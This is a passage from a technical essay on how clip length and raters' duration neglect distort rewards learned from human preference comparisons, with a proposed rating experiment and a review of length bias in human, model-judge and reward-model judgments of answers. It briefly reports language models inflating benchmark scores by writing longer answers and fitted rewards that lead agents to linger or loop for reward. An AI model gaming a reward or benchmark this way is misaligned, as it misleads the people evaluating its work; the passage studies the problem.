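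D-REX also shows that labels can ignore length even when no human supplies them. In its simulated robot experiments, clips could be up to 50 steps long, and each label depended only on which source trajectory contained more noise. The labels therefore ignored any difference in length between two clips, just as an averaging rater would.

An earlier method, T-REX, learned a reward for Pong that favoured long, close matches. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, gave it 12 ranked demonstrations per game and fitted rewards so that the better demonstration in each pair had the larger total. All the Pong demonstrations were losses, and a losing player who wins more points also plays a longer match, so the longer demonstrations were probably also the better ones.

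The 20-against-10 problem cannot have caused this, however, because Brown and colleagues trained the Pong reward on clips of equal length. They also required the clip from the better game to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one, so that rewards would rise as a game progressed. The network may have learned to recognise late or closely fought play. Brown and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to poor demonstrations. T-REX also passed its rewards through a sigmoid, which would have encouraged long games in any case.

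In another experiment, Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking with human judgments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of full-game demonstrations side by side and chose the better performance. Six people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Their choices agreed with the true scores 88% of the time in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. With these labels, the Pong agent's average score fell from −2 to −13, and the Enduro agent scored almost nothing instead of 587. The Q*bert agent, however, did better than before.

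These judgments resemble comparisons of unequal segments, because full games usually differ in length. But the published accuracies do not separate pairs by length, so we cannot tell from them whether people who chose wrongly favoured longer games, favoured shorter ones, or ignored length. Many of the mistakes may have happened because it is hard to keep score while watching two videos.

### Raters who give length some weight

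People in the sound and coin experiments gave length some weight, but less than a full sum would. To see how much is enough to keep zero in the right place, take the earlier family of scores without its bonus per step:

$$S = \left(\frac{n}{10}\right)^{a} \bar r$$

Dividing by 10 means that a 10-step clip always scores its mean quality. Taking the first person, who values steady holding at +3 and wobbling at +1, and fitting the same six pairs gives these step rewards:

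| Exponent $a$ | $g$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full sum) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0 (average) | 0.06 | −0.06 |

As $a$ falls, the reward for wobbling shrinks much faster than the reward for steady holding, and it turns negative below about 0.44. In the sound experiments, the estimated exponents were between 0.4 and 0.7 for every task except separate ratings, so in this example people who compare clips might give length just enough weight to keep the sign right, or slightly too little. The results for the second person mirror these. At an exponent of 0.4, the fitted reward for steady carrying becomes slightly positive, and the robot lingers.

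This threshold depends on the true rewards. If wobbling were worth +3 and steady holding +5, length would affect the rater's choices more, and the signs would stay correct with a smaller exponent. The risk of a wrong sign is greatest for states whose true value is close to zero, where a wrong decision also loses the least reward per step. This limits the harm in short episodes, but less so when an agent can stay in such a state for thousands of steps.

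The fitted rewards have the wrong proportions even when their signs are correct. At an exponent of 0.5, the fitted reward for steady holding is about 17 times the reward for wobbling, although the true ratio is 3. Suppose the robot has to choose between 10 steady steps, after which the episode ends, and 40 wobbly ones. To the first person these are worth 30 and 40, but the fitted sums are about 1.6 and 0.4. The robot therefore chooses the 10 steady steps, although it would not end the episode early if it gained no reward by doing so.

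An additive duration effect leads to a different error. Suppose the rater averages, but every extra step adds 0.1 to a clip's score regardless of its quality. The best fit is about $g = 0.16$ and $b = 0.04$. Both rewards are roughly 0.1 higher than for the plain averaging rater, so the rater's preference for length appears in the learned reward as a constant bonus for each step. If the rater instead subtracts 0.1 per step, the fitted rewards become −0.04 and −0.16.

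The sign of both rewards now depends on how the rater feels about clip length, which may have little to do with the task. A rater who finds long clips tedious could teach an agent to end its episodes early, while one who trusts longer clips more because they provide more evidence could teach it to prolong them.

Raters who follow the peak-end rule can reverse the sign of a step's learned reward when a bad episode ends mildly. For the second person, suppose one clip shows 10 wobbly steps at −3 each, and another shows the same 10 steps followed by 5 steady ones at −1 each. The longer clip is worse because its extra steps add delay. But a peak-end rater averages the worst and last moments, scores the short clip −3 and the long one −2, and so prefers the long one with log-odds of 1.

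In the summed-return model, the first 10 steps cancel because both clips contain them, so the 5 steady steps must account for the whole preference. This gives $5g = 1$, so each steady step gets a reward of +0.2, although its true value is −1. A rater who simply averages the steps produces the same sign reversal, but with a smaller reward of about +0.13 per step. With the signs changed, the rule penalises mildly good endings. If 5 steps worth +1 each were added to 10 steps worth +3 each, each added step would get a reward of −0.2.

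In the cold-water experiment, 22 of 32 students chose to repeat the trial with an extra 30 seconds of milder pain. If a program fitted summed rewards to those choices, treating the first 60 seconds of both trials as equal, it would give each second in painful water at around 15 °C a reward of about +0.026. An agent that maximised this reward would keep the hand in the water indefinitely. A reward for the ending itself would represent a liking for gentle endings much better, but the summed-return model can only assign rewards to individual steps.

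### Equal lengths and a fixed horizon

The mismatch does not harm an agent's decisions if every clip has the same length, the rater takes a plain average, and every episode lasts for a fixed number of steps. The fitted rewards then differ from the rater's only in their scale and zero point, neither of which affects the best behaviour. For example, the gap between the fitted rewards for G and B is 0.2 with 10-step clips and 0.1 with 20-step clips.

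Many systems meet the first of these conditions. *SP3O* (2026), a method that trains an agent from segment preferences without fitting a reward, uses a single segment length $L$ and analyses how to choose it. A rater who can watch $N$ steps per update can compare $N/(2L)$ pairs. Long segments therefore leave fewer pairs, which makes the estimates noisier. If segments are very short, the result depends on the rater's imperfect guess about what happens afterwards.

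A language model that answers a single question is an extreme case of a fixed horizon if its whole answer counts as one step. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal a constant that depends only on the prompt. The missing absolute zero is harmless here because the model has to give some answer and cannot earn zero by declining to take part. This argument applies only to the constant, so it does not rule out a preference for longer answers.

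Using clips of equal length within each pair does not fully prevent the distortion. Suppose there is a third state, M, halfway between G and B, and the averaging rater has log-odds of 2 for G over M and of 2 for M over B. If people compare G with M in 20-step clips and M with B in 10-step clips, the fitted reward gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 per step. In an episode fixed at 100 steps, the learned reward for 50 steps of G and 50 of B is then 5 less than for 100 steps of M, although the rater considers them equal. The error comes from treating the same strength of preference as a larger difference per step when the clips are shorter.

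Using clips of equal length does not prevent peak-end judgments either. People can judge an otherwise good clip with one bad moment to be as bad as one with five, provided that the last moment is the same. A program that adds step rewards will infer the wrong rewards from such choices, whatever the clips' length.

Comparing complete episodes brings unequal lengths back. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated feedback to compare whole trajectories that begin and end in the same state, although this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. Summed return and regret agree on these comparisons if outcomes are deterministic, but an averaging rater differs from both. On the grid where every step is worth −1, a direct route of 6 steps and a detour of 10 have the same mean, so the averaging rater would have no preference between them.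 Hardly anyone who knew the goal would judge that way. When complete episodes have an obvious purpose, people are likely to care about length much more than the averaging rater does, so the distortions calculated above are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

A misplaced zero can also slow down training even when it doesn't change which behaviour is best. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that, in tasks that never end, subtracting an estimate of the average reward improved every algorithm it tested, and that this helps when the rewards contain a large constant. Standard algorithms estimate long-run totals, and a large constant can make those totals much larger than the differences between actions that the agent needs to learn.

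*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a more drastic effect with a hand-written reward for an agent that adjusts a search algorithm's settings while it runs. When the researchers added a positive constant to each step's reward, training failed completely on problems larger than size 50, whereas a negative constant such as −3 helped. They attribute the difference to exploration, since an agent rewarded for its first attempts is less likely to try anything else. The task is to solve the problem quickly, so the positive constant may also have encouraged slow runs by adding reward for each extra step.

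## How trajectory comparisons handle length, and how to measure its effect

Researchers who ask people to compare clips of an agent's behaviour usually cut both clips to the same length, so duration neglect can't affect the comparison. In one dataset that paired shorter clips with longer ones, whether the summed-return model could learn the task at all depended on a few hundred extra comparisons.

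### What raters see

Christiano and colleagues used clips of simulated robots that lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and Atari clips that lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair of clips. They judged several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

Christiano and colleagues chose these clip lengths for efficiency. The reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. Raters needed a while to understand the situation even in a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest clips in this linear range. These findings are about collecting labels efficiently and don't measure how much weight raters give to duration.

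They also had to choose a zero point for reward, because their comparisons did not determine one. They shifted the learned rewards so that the mean was zero. The instructions for the Atari games fitted this choice, perhaps by accident. Some clips began after the player had already died, and contractors could treat these as "purely average play", so time after death counted as much as average play. Knox and colleagues instead fix the reward at zero once an episode ends, which makes the time after it worth nothing on the task's own scale. If average play earns 0.1 per step, ten steps after the episode ends are worth 1 under the first convention and 0 under the second.

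Other instructions told raters how to combine the moments of a clip. In one task, a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a target, and contractors were told to rate a clip that was near for a while and far for a while below one that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout. Someone who added up the distances might see no difference. The summed-return model can still fit such choices if the penalty grows faster than the distance. With a squared penalty, for example, alternating between distances 0 and 2 gives twice the total penalty of staying at 1. But these raters were following a rule they had been given, so their choices are weak evidence of how people judge clips without one.

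Bewley and Lecue used whole episodes of fixed length, 200 steps in three tasks and 300 in a lunar landing task. The landing software normally ends an episode when the craft lands, crashes or drifts away, but they disabled this, so an early landing did not shorten the episode. Sixty-two people took part in their survey, and each judged about ten pairs per task.

They looped both clips side by side with no time limit to guard against the peak-end effect, but looping would hide a difference in length. A 10-second clip would play twice while a 20-second clip played once, so the viewer would see 20 seconds of each. Freezing the shorter clip on its last frame would keep the difference visible, much like the fixed-width charts that made Liersch and McKenzie's readers more sensitive to duration.

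Three papers from 2026, given as examples rather than a survey of the field, remove length from the comparison in other ways. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms on pairs of equally long segments. It used the summed-return model, and a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) replaced the human rater with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model ranked three to five single frames by how far the task had progressed. A frame has no duration, so an open drawer looks the same whether the robot took 50 steps to open it or 500.

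Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used paths of unequal length from 876 corrections by 120 people, who interrupted a robot and redirected it. They assumed that each person preferred the corrected path to the one the robot had planned, and scored each path by the average value of its time steps. In a second version, they resampled both paths to 30 points, so that a slow path and a fast one had the same number of steps. But they inferred these preferences from the corrections and did not ask anyone to compare the two paths.

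### Early endings in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues showed people clips that ended at different times. They taught participants the rules of a delivery game scored in dollars. A move on plain road costs 1 dollar and a move on brick costs 2, a coin gives back 1 dollar, and a roadblock costs 1 more. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each participant drove the van in practice rounds and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded data from anyone who did poorly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 of the 143 people and 1,812 choices.

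In the first stage of data collection, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. A reward function fitted to the 1,437 choices from this stage with the summed-return model led to a policy that scored −12.7, where 1 is optimal and 0 is moving at random. Fitting the same choices with the regret model led to a policy that scored 0.999.

In the second stage, the researchers tried to rescue the summed-return model. They took clips that finished in an ending and made two shorter versions of each, one without its first move and one without its first two. A rater might then compare the last three moves of a trip with the last two moves of the same trip. Other new pairs matched a clip that reached an ending with one that did not. The paper reports that this stage added 311 choices, but the two stages then add up to 64 fewer than its stated total. With all the data,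 the summed-return model came close to optimal. When the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings, the score returned to −12.7.

These pairs determine the fitted cost of a move. Both clips contain the same ending, which cancels, so the modelled log-odds of choosing the longer clip equal the reward of the extra move. If that reward is −1 dollar, the model predicts that raters choose the longer clip 27% of the time. If raters ignored the extra move and split evenly, the fitted cost would be zero. The equal-length pairs would still put a coin one dollar above plain road, and coins in this game never run out. The van could then drive on and off a coin cell forever, gaining a dollar every two moves under the fitted reward but actually losing a dollar each time.

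The learned policies were close to optimal, so the raters were probably not indifferent to the extra moves. But this does not show that they added up the penalties. The table gives the scores of a three-move clip and its two-move version on plain road under three rules.

| Rule | Destination, 3 moves | Destination, 2 moves | Sheep, 3 moves | Sheep, 2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 48 | 49 | −52 | −51 |
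| Mean | 16 | 24.5 | −17.3 | −25.5 |
| Peak-end average | 50 | 50 | −50 | −50 |

Summing and averaging both favour the shorter clip when the trip ends at the destination. When it ends at a sheep, someone who sums still prefers the shorter clip, which wastes less money, while someone who averages prefers the longer one, because the extra moves dilute the crash. (This mean leaves out the blank steps after the ending. If it counted them as zeros, it would agree with the sum.)

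Knox and colleagues pooled these choices with all the others, but they published the dataset, so anyone could check by analyzing the sheep pairs separately. A preference for the longer clip would point to averaging. If people preferred the shorter one, that would fit summing, but it would also fit regret if the extra move was itself a mistake.

The same data show that raters used information from beyond the clips. The researchers gave each model the true rewards and measured how well it predicted the choices by its cross-entropy, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.693. The summed-return model scored 0.620 and the regret model 0.573. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the summed reward and for the best return still available from the first and last states, scored 0.548. Relative to a weight of 1 for the summed reward, the last state had a weight of 0.94 and the first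 state −0.53. Where the van ended up counted almost as much as the money it made or lost on the way. An experimenter who lengthens a clip by letting the van drive further also changes where it stops, and could easily mistake the effect of the new position for an effect of length.

### A proposed test

The following method is a proposal, not an established one. It uses a task with stated rewards, so that the experimenter knows the quality of every clip and raters agree on whether more of the behaviour it shows is good. Suppose a robot holding a cup earns 2 points for each steady second and 1 point for each second with a slight wobble, and loses 1 point for each second of dripping and 2 for each second of pouring. Each clip shows one behaviour for 10, 20 or 40 seconds, which gives 12 clips and 66 possible pairs.

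Each clip should appear equally often on the left and on the right, and the order of the pairs should vary between raters. The clips should start and end with the robot in the same position. Raters should also know that the robot switches off after every clip, so that a missing second is worth nothing. The experimenter then fits a logistic regression to the choices:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_q\,(q_1-q_2) + \beta_n\,(n_1-n_2) + \beta_s\,(q_1n_1-q_2n_2)$$

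Here $P$ is the probability of choosing the left clip (clip 1), $q$ is the quality per second and $n$ is the length in seconds. The first coefficient, $\beta_0$, captures any general preference for the left side. The last term is the difference between the clips' summed rewards, each of which is quality times length. Multiplying the difference in quality by the difference in length would be a mistake, because that product stays the same when the clips swap sides, while the log-odds should change sign.

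| Rater | $\beta_q$ | $\beta_n$ | $\beta_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, with zero where the task puts it | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Sums, with zero at quality $z$ | 0 | $-z\beta_s$ | Positive |
| Averages and neglects duration | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Averages, with an additive duration effect | Positive | Not 0 | 0 |
| Gives length partial weight | Positive | 0 | Positive |

The second row lets us estimate a rater's own reward zero as $-\beta_n/\beta_s$. A rater who judges by regret also belongs in this row, with an estimated zero close to 2, the most the robot can earn per second. If raters forget that the robot switches off and imagine it carrying on as usual, the estimate should be close to the reward per second they expect it to earn.

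The clips have to include both good and bad behaviour. If every clip were good, longer clips would nearly always have larger sums, and it would be hard to tell an additive effect from summing. The experimenter should also leave quality on its stated scale. Statistical software often subtracts the mean from each variable before multiplying them, and doing so here would move the zero and change the meaning of $\beta_n$.

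For a rater who gives length partial weight, doubling a clip's length from 10 to 20 seconds multiplies its score by $(\beta_q+20\beta_s)/(\beta_q+10\beta_s)$. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the exponent $a$ in the score $n^a\,\bar r$. Fitting the 20- and 40-second clips separately would show whether the exponent falls as clips get longer, as it should if earlier moments fade.

Detecting a small effect of length takes many comparisons. Suppose a 10-second clip has a score of 1. A rater who sums picks the 20-second version 73% of the time, and about 35 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even split. A rater with an exponent of 0.4 picks it only 58% of the time, and the same chance of detection would take about 310 choices. A non-significant coefficient in a small study is therefore poor evidence of neglect. The experimenter should report how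 large an effect the data can rule out. They should also fit each rater separately where possible, because averaging raters who favour longer clips with raters who favour shorter ones can look like indifference.

A within-person design, in which every rater sees all three lengths, probably overstates how much people normally care about duration, because varying a feature in front of the same person draws attention to it. Kahneman raised the same objection to the sound experiments. To avoid this, the experimenter could show a second group a series of equal-length pairs with one unequal pair among them, and compare that one choice across people. This takes many more participants, because each contributes only one useful choice. But the within-person result is the better guide for a project whose raters will see clips of many lengths.

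Stated rewards probably push in the same direction. Someone who knows that a steady second earns 2 points can multiply by the number of such seconds, but raters in most projects have no such number. A third group could be told only which behaviours are good, which are bad and how they rank. If length affected this group's comparisons much less, the points would explain part of the effect.

### Remedies and how they fail

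Equal-length clips are the simplest remedy because they leave no difference in length to sway raters, but the developer then has to set the reward's zero point. If developers use equal lengths, longer clips may be better than very short ones. Knox and colleagues ran simulations on 30 random grids, using datasets in which every clip had the same length, from 1 to 20 steps. Longer clips clearly helped the summed-return model. The average rank correlation between length and performance was .80 when the simulated raters made no errors and .51 when they did. Part of the gain may have come from clips that reached an ending early, which should be more common among long clips and which help determine the zero point. But the simulated raters counted all 20 steps of the longest clips, which people may not do.

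Padding a clip after its ending supplies a zero point, as in the delivery game. But this zero point can be only as accurate as the raters' attention to the extra moves, and the method requires raters to place no value on time after the ending.

Averaging the rewards within each clip, as Wang and Fitzgerald do, correctly describes a rater who neglects duration. But a constant added to every step reward cancels when the model compares two averages, so averaging discards the information that raters who do consider duration give about where zero reward lies.

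If people count every second, someone who wants a hot cup held will usually prefer 20 seconds of wobbling to 10, and someone who wants it delivered hardly ever will. An averaging model predicts 50% for both, whatever reward it learns. Wang and Fitzgerald use the learned values to infer a person's goal and to forecast corrections, and the lack of a zero point for reward probably does little harm there. It would matter a great deal for an agent that decides when to stop.

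Developers can avoid choosing between the sum and the mean by fitting a length exponent $a$ together with the step rewards. The agent then maximises the ordinary sum of those rewards. If the raters follow this rule, the fit can recover the zero point of the rewards for any exponent above 0, but each pair gives less information about it as the exponent falls. For a 10-second clip paired with a 20-second one, shifting the zero has an effect proportional to $2^a-1$. A developer would therefore need about 6 times as many of these pairs at an exponent of 0.5, and about 45 times as many at 0.2, to locate the zero as precisely as with a rater who sums.

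Summing the fitted rewards treats a low exponent as an error in the rater's judgment. But a rater who sincerely thinks the second ten seconds of carrying are worth less than the first ten would have the same exponent, and for that rater the correction would be wrong.

A neural network can learn attention weights that estimate how much each moment in a clip contributes to a person's choice. The clip's score becomes $\sum_t w_t r_t$, where the network sets each weight $w_t$ after processing the whole clip. This is more flexible than the usual unweighted sum, which Christiano and colleagues note could be read as assuming that people do not care when things happen within a clip. Learned weights could also help with credit assignment, which means working out which steps led to a good judgment. Bewley and Lecue instead spread the credit for each episode evenly over its steps, and in one maze their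 agent learned to get most of the way to the food but no further. They suspected this happened because most of the recorded episodes that got that far had gone on to reach the food.

But attention weights often add up to one, which makes the score a weighted average, so the constant cancels again. If the weights can have any total, the same choice can be fitted with a large reward and a small weight or with a small reward and a large weight. The developer must also decide whether to keep the weights in what the agent maximises. Keeping them could pass a peak-end bias on to the agent, while dropping them assumes that they describe only the rater's bias and not what the rater values. The weights also depend on the whole clip, so they can't yet be computed in the middle of an episode.

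Displaying durations, with a timer on each clip or a shared time bar, should at least ensure that raters notice the difference. In earlier experiments, people gave length more weight when they saw fixed-width charts or had to estimate how long a sound lasted. But the display may create the effect the researcher wants to measure. If two clips look alike except that one is labeled 10 seconds and the other 20, raters may conclude that the question is about time. Some may still prefer the shorter clip and others the longer one unless the task description also specifies whether the robot should hurry.

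A developer could also ask raters, after each clip, whether the robot should stop now or carry on in the same way for ten more seconds and then stop. The person who wants the hot cup held would let even a wobbling robot carry on, while the person waiting for a delivery would stop even a steady one once the cup was at the table. Equal-length comparisons already establish the differences between step rewards, but not the constant added to all of them. The developer could find that constant by asking about behaviour near the boundary between stopping and carrying on. Raters who judge clips by their average can also answer, because they only have to compare ten more seconds of the behaviour with none, which requires no adding up.

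This argument rests on algebra, not an experiment, and raters may not answer the question as asked. They may take "carry on" to mean that the robot could steady itself or finish the job, and then their answer includes the value of a better future. They may also consider what else the robot could do once it has stopped. A task that can end in several ways needs a question about each, since setting the cup down and dropping it both end the carrying.

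## Length preferences in judgments of language-model answers

Researchers seldom cut language-model answers to equal length before comparing them, so there are thousands of human choices between a shorter answer and a longer one. Such data are mostly missing for robot clips. People often prefer the longer answer, but this is length bias only if they prefer it more than its quality warrants, and longer answers are often better.

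### What people choose

Lawyers changed their minds about which of two legal documents was better after the weaker one became longer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate, and 51 practising lawyers judged the results. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, but the higher-quality output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs.

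To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues asked lawyers to return and judge pairs they had already seen. The excellent output stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent output by as much as it had previously been shorter. Across 300 such judgments by 12 lawyers, the share choosing the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few lawyers (95% confidence interval 11 to 41 percentage points), but length, or something that changed with it, clearly affected their choices.

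Ordinary users show a weaker preference. On Search Arena, a public website, people put their own question to two anonymous models that can search the web, then vote for an answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a term for length to about 12,000 votes and estimated a coefficient of 0.334. By this estimate, an answer one unit longer on their normalised length scale has a 58% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. For questions that only required looking up a fact, the coefficient was 0.156, which gives a 54% chance.

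Length also predicts ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people rated in late 2023 for PRISM, a public dataset. Before rating, these people said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Among answers to the same prompt, length was at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text features designed to capture those qualities. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more.

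In other data, the preference for longer answers is small or absent. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. If the answers in a typical pair differed by 300 characters, choosing the longer one about 53% of the time would produce this 16-character gap. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and unpreferred answers, whether people or a model ranked them.

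People can even prefer the shorter text. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model lengthen answers while changing nothing else, and three people judged each of 100 pairs. The majority favoured the longer version in only 33.7% of cases. This matches 30 of the 89 pairs that remained after the researchers excluded ties and split votes. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be between 24% and 44%.

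These results are compatible if the effect of length can vary. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to add words without adding content, whereas the longer answers on Search Arena and the longer legal documents probably did contain more content.

### Separating length from quality

Researchers have three main ways to separate the two. One is to compare only answers of similar length, which is easy to understand but discards most of the data. Sometimes few pairs are close in length. In the quarter of legal pairs with the smallest length gaps, the two outputs still differed by up to 337 words.

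A related approach keeps pairs of unequal length and splits them by whether the better answer is longer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a judge's length bias as its accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set entirely from votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. Such votes are useful for detecting a reward model that relies on length, but they can't show how often people vote this way.

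Another way to control for length is to include it in a regression. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did this after finding that people preferred longer summaries within a range of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The regression predicted each choice using the systems that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gave the predicted preference at equal length, and the system trained on human feedback still beat the supervised baseline.

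The legal data can serve as a worked example. Take only the comparisons of excellent with intermediate outputs, and let $n_E$ and $n_I$ be their lengths in words. The model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q + b\,\ln\frac{n_E}{n_I}$$

where $P$ is the chance that a lawyer chooses the excellent output, $q$ is its advantage at equal length, and $b$ is the effect of length. In the original data, excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, say 1,000 words against 500. The new intermediate version would then have 1,500 words. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.69 before the change and −0.41 after it.

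Lawyers chose the excellent output 74.4% of the time before the change and 42.8% after it, which correspond to log-odds of 1.07 and −0.29. This gives two equations:

$$1.07 = q + 0.69\,b \qquad\qquad -0.29 = q - 0.41\,b$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $b = 1.24$, and then $q = 0.21$. At equal length, the predicted chance of choosing the excellent output is 55%, compared with 74% in the original data. If two outputs were equal in quality and one was twice as long, the longer one would win 70% of the time.

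The answer depends on the form of the length term. If only the direction of the gap matters, with the term set to +1 when the excellent output is longer and −1 when it is shorter, the same percentages give 60% at equal length. Yang and colleagues used a version of this model that works directly with percentages and got 58.6%. There is some reason to favour direction over size, because in the original comparisons lawyers chose the longer and better output 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest, with no significant trend.

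A regression of this kind can also remove real differences in quality. If an excellent memo is longer because it deals with more of the client's problem, the regression attributes the benefit of that extra work to length. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the excellent outputs' advantage is associated with length, but they note that some of that could come from better analysis.

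*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied the regression to an automatic benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), models could raise their scores on the original benchmark by writing more. The correction raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena introduced its own controls for length and formatting the same year, and Miroyan and colleagues followed that method. Length can still affect a corrected score, though. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

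Rewriting an answer at a different length avoids the need for a regression, but only if the content stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the lengthened answer with a version that the model had shortened again, so that both texts had been rewritten. Even so, language models tend to add content when asked for more words. In one of the paper's examples, the lengthened answer about exercise recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which the short version does not mention.

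### Language models as judges

Many developers use language models to compare answers because human judgments are slow and expensive. How much these judges favour longer answers varies with the model and the test. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The intended verdict was a tie. The score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

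| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama can be distinguished from chance, but those for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are too close to zero. The same judges favoured formatted text over plain prose more strongly than they favoured length, with scores of up to +0.76.

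Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the two judges with no clear preference for expanded text could still detect missing content.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much smaller effects, with all 21 judges scoring below 0.011 for verbosity bias on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversational questions. The paper used a single set of instructions and one way of measuring the length gap, and it warns against concluding that the bias has gone. Its scores can't be compared directly with Soumik's because the two measure the bias differently. Soumik's five judges all date from 2024 or 2025, while *Reliability without Validity* includes newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

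Studies disagree on whether model judges favor length more than people do. In *Play Favorites* (2025), model judges' scores rose with length, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same answers. Those judges apparently rewarded length about as much as the human raters had. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead found a large gap, with their three model judges departing from human preferences most on length and vagueness.

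The difference probably comes from the material. Where longer answers are usually better, a judge that favours longer answers and one that favours better answers give similar scores. Rewriting breaks the link between length and quality, which exposes the difference between the judges. Similarly, in *AudioJudge* (2025), every audio model tested favoured the longer of two spoken answers that had been rated equally good.

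### Trained reward models

A reward model for text can learn to score longer answers higher, even without step rewards to add up. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this to training data in which longer answers appear too often among the ones people chose. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found, on three datasets, that training with such reward models relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer.

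Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on the rewritten pairs. On average, the models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, whereas people judging the same pairs preferred it 33.7% of the time.

The researchers then trained the reward models further on 1,000 extra pairs in which a lengthened answer always lost. This lowered the 60.1% by about 15 points, so the models chose the longer text less often. But they did not clearly get better at predicting when people would choose it. Their rate of disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 11.

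Developers of newer reward models have tried to reduce length bias and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems, where a correct solution can be made longer and stay correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. They measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

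All five models were sensitive to length, but not in the same direction. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise and much better when it was verbose, so it was rewarding length rather than correct arithmetic. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove a preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was verbose, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above it.

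A reward model's length preference depends on the people who supplied the comparisons, which answers the developer kept, and how the developer tried to correct them, so it cannot serve as a measurement of what people prefer.

### Why more text wins when more time does not

The lawyers, the PRISM raters and the users of Search Arena all favoured longer answers. Duration neglect seems to predict that they would ignore length, because a rater who averages quality should like three good paragraphs as much as six equally good ones.

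The most obvious explanation is that a longer answer usually adds information, whereas twenty seconds of steady carrying repeat what ten seconds showed. The human results fit this well. People favour longer answers when the extra words are likely to carry content, favour them less when they only want a fact, and mostly reject padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work on model judges that split an answer's win rate into desirability and "information mass", measured by how unpredictable the text is, and concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. But a false claim can be just as unpredictable as a true one, so information mass measures how much information an answer contains, not how useful it is.

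An averaging rater would also reject padding, because empty sentences lower an answer's average value while leaving its total unchanged. So would a rater who adds up value but counts the time wasted on each empty sentence as a small loss. The 33.7% figure fits both rules, so it provides little evidence about which one people follow.

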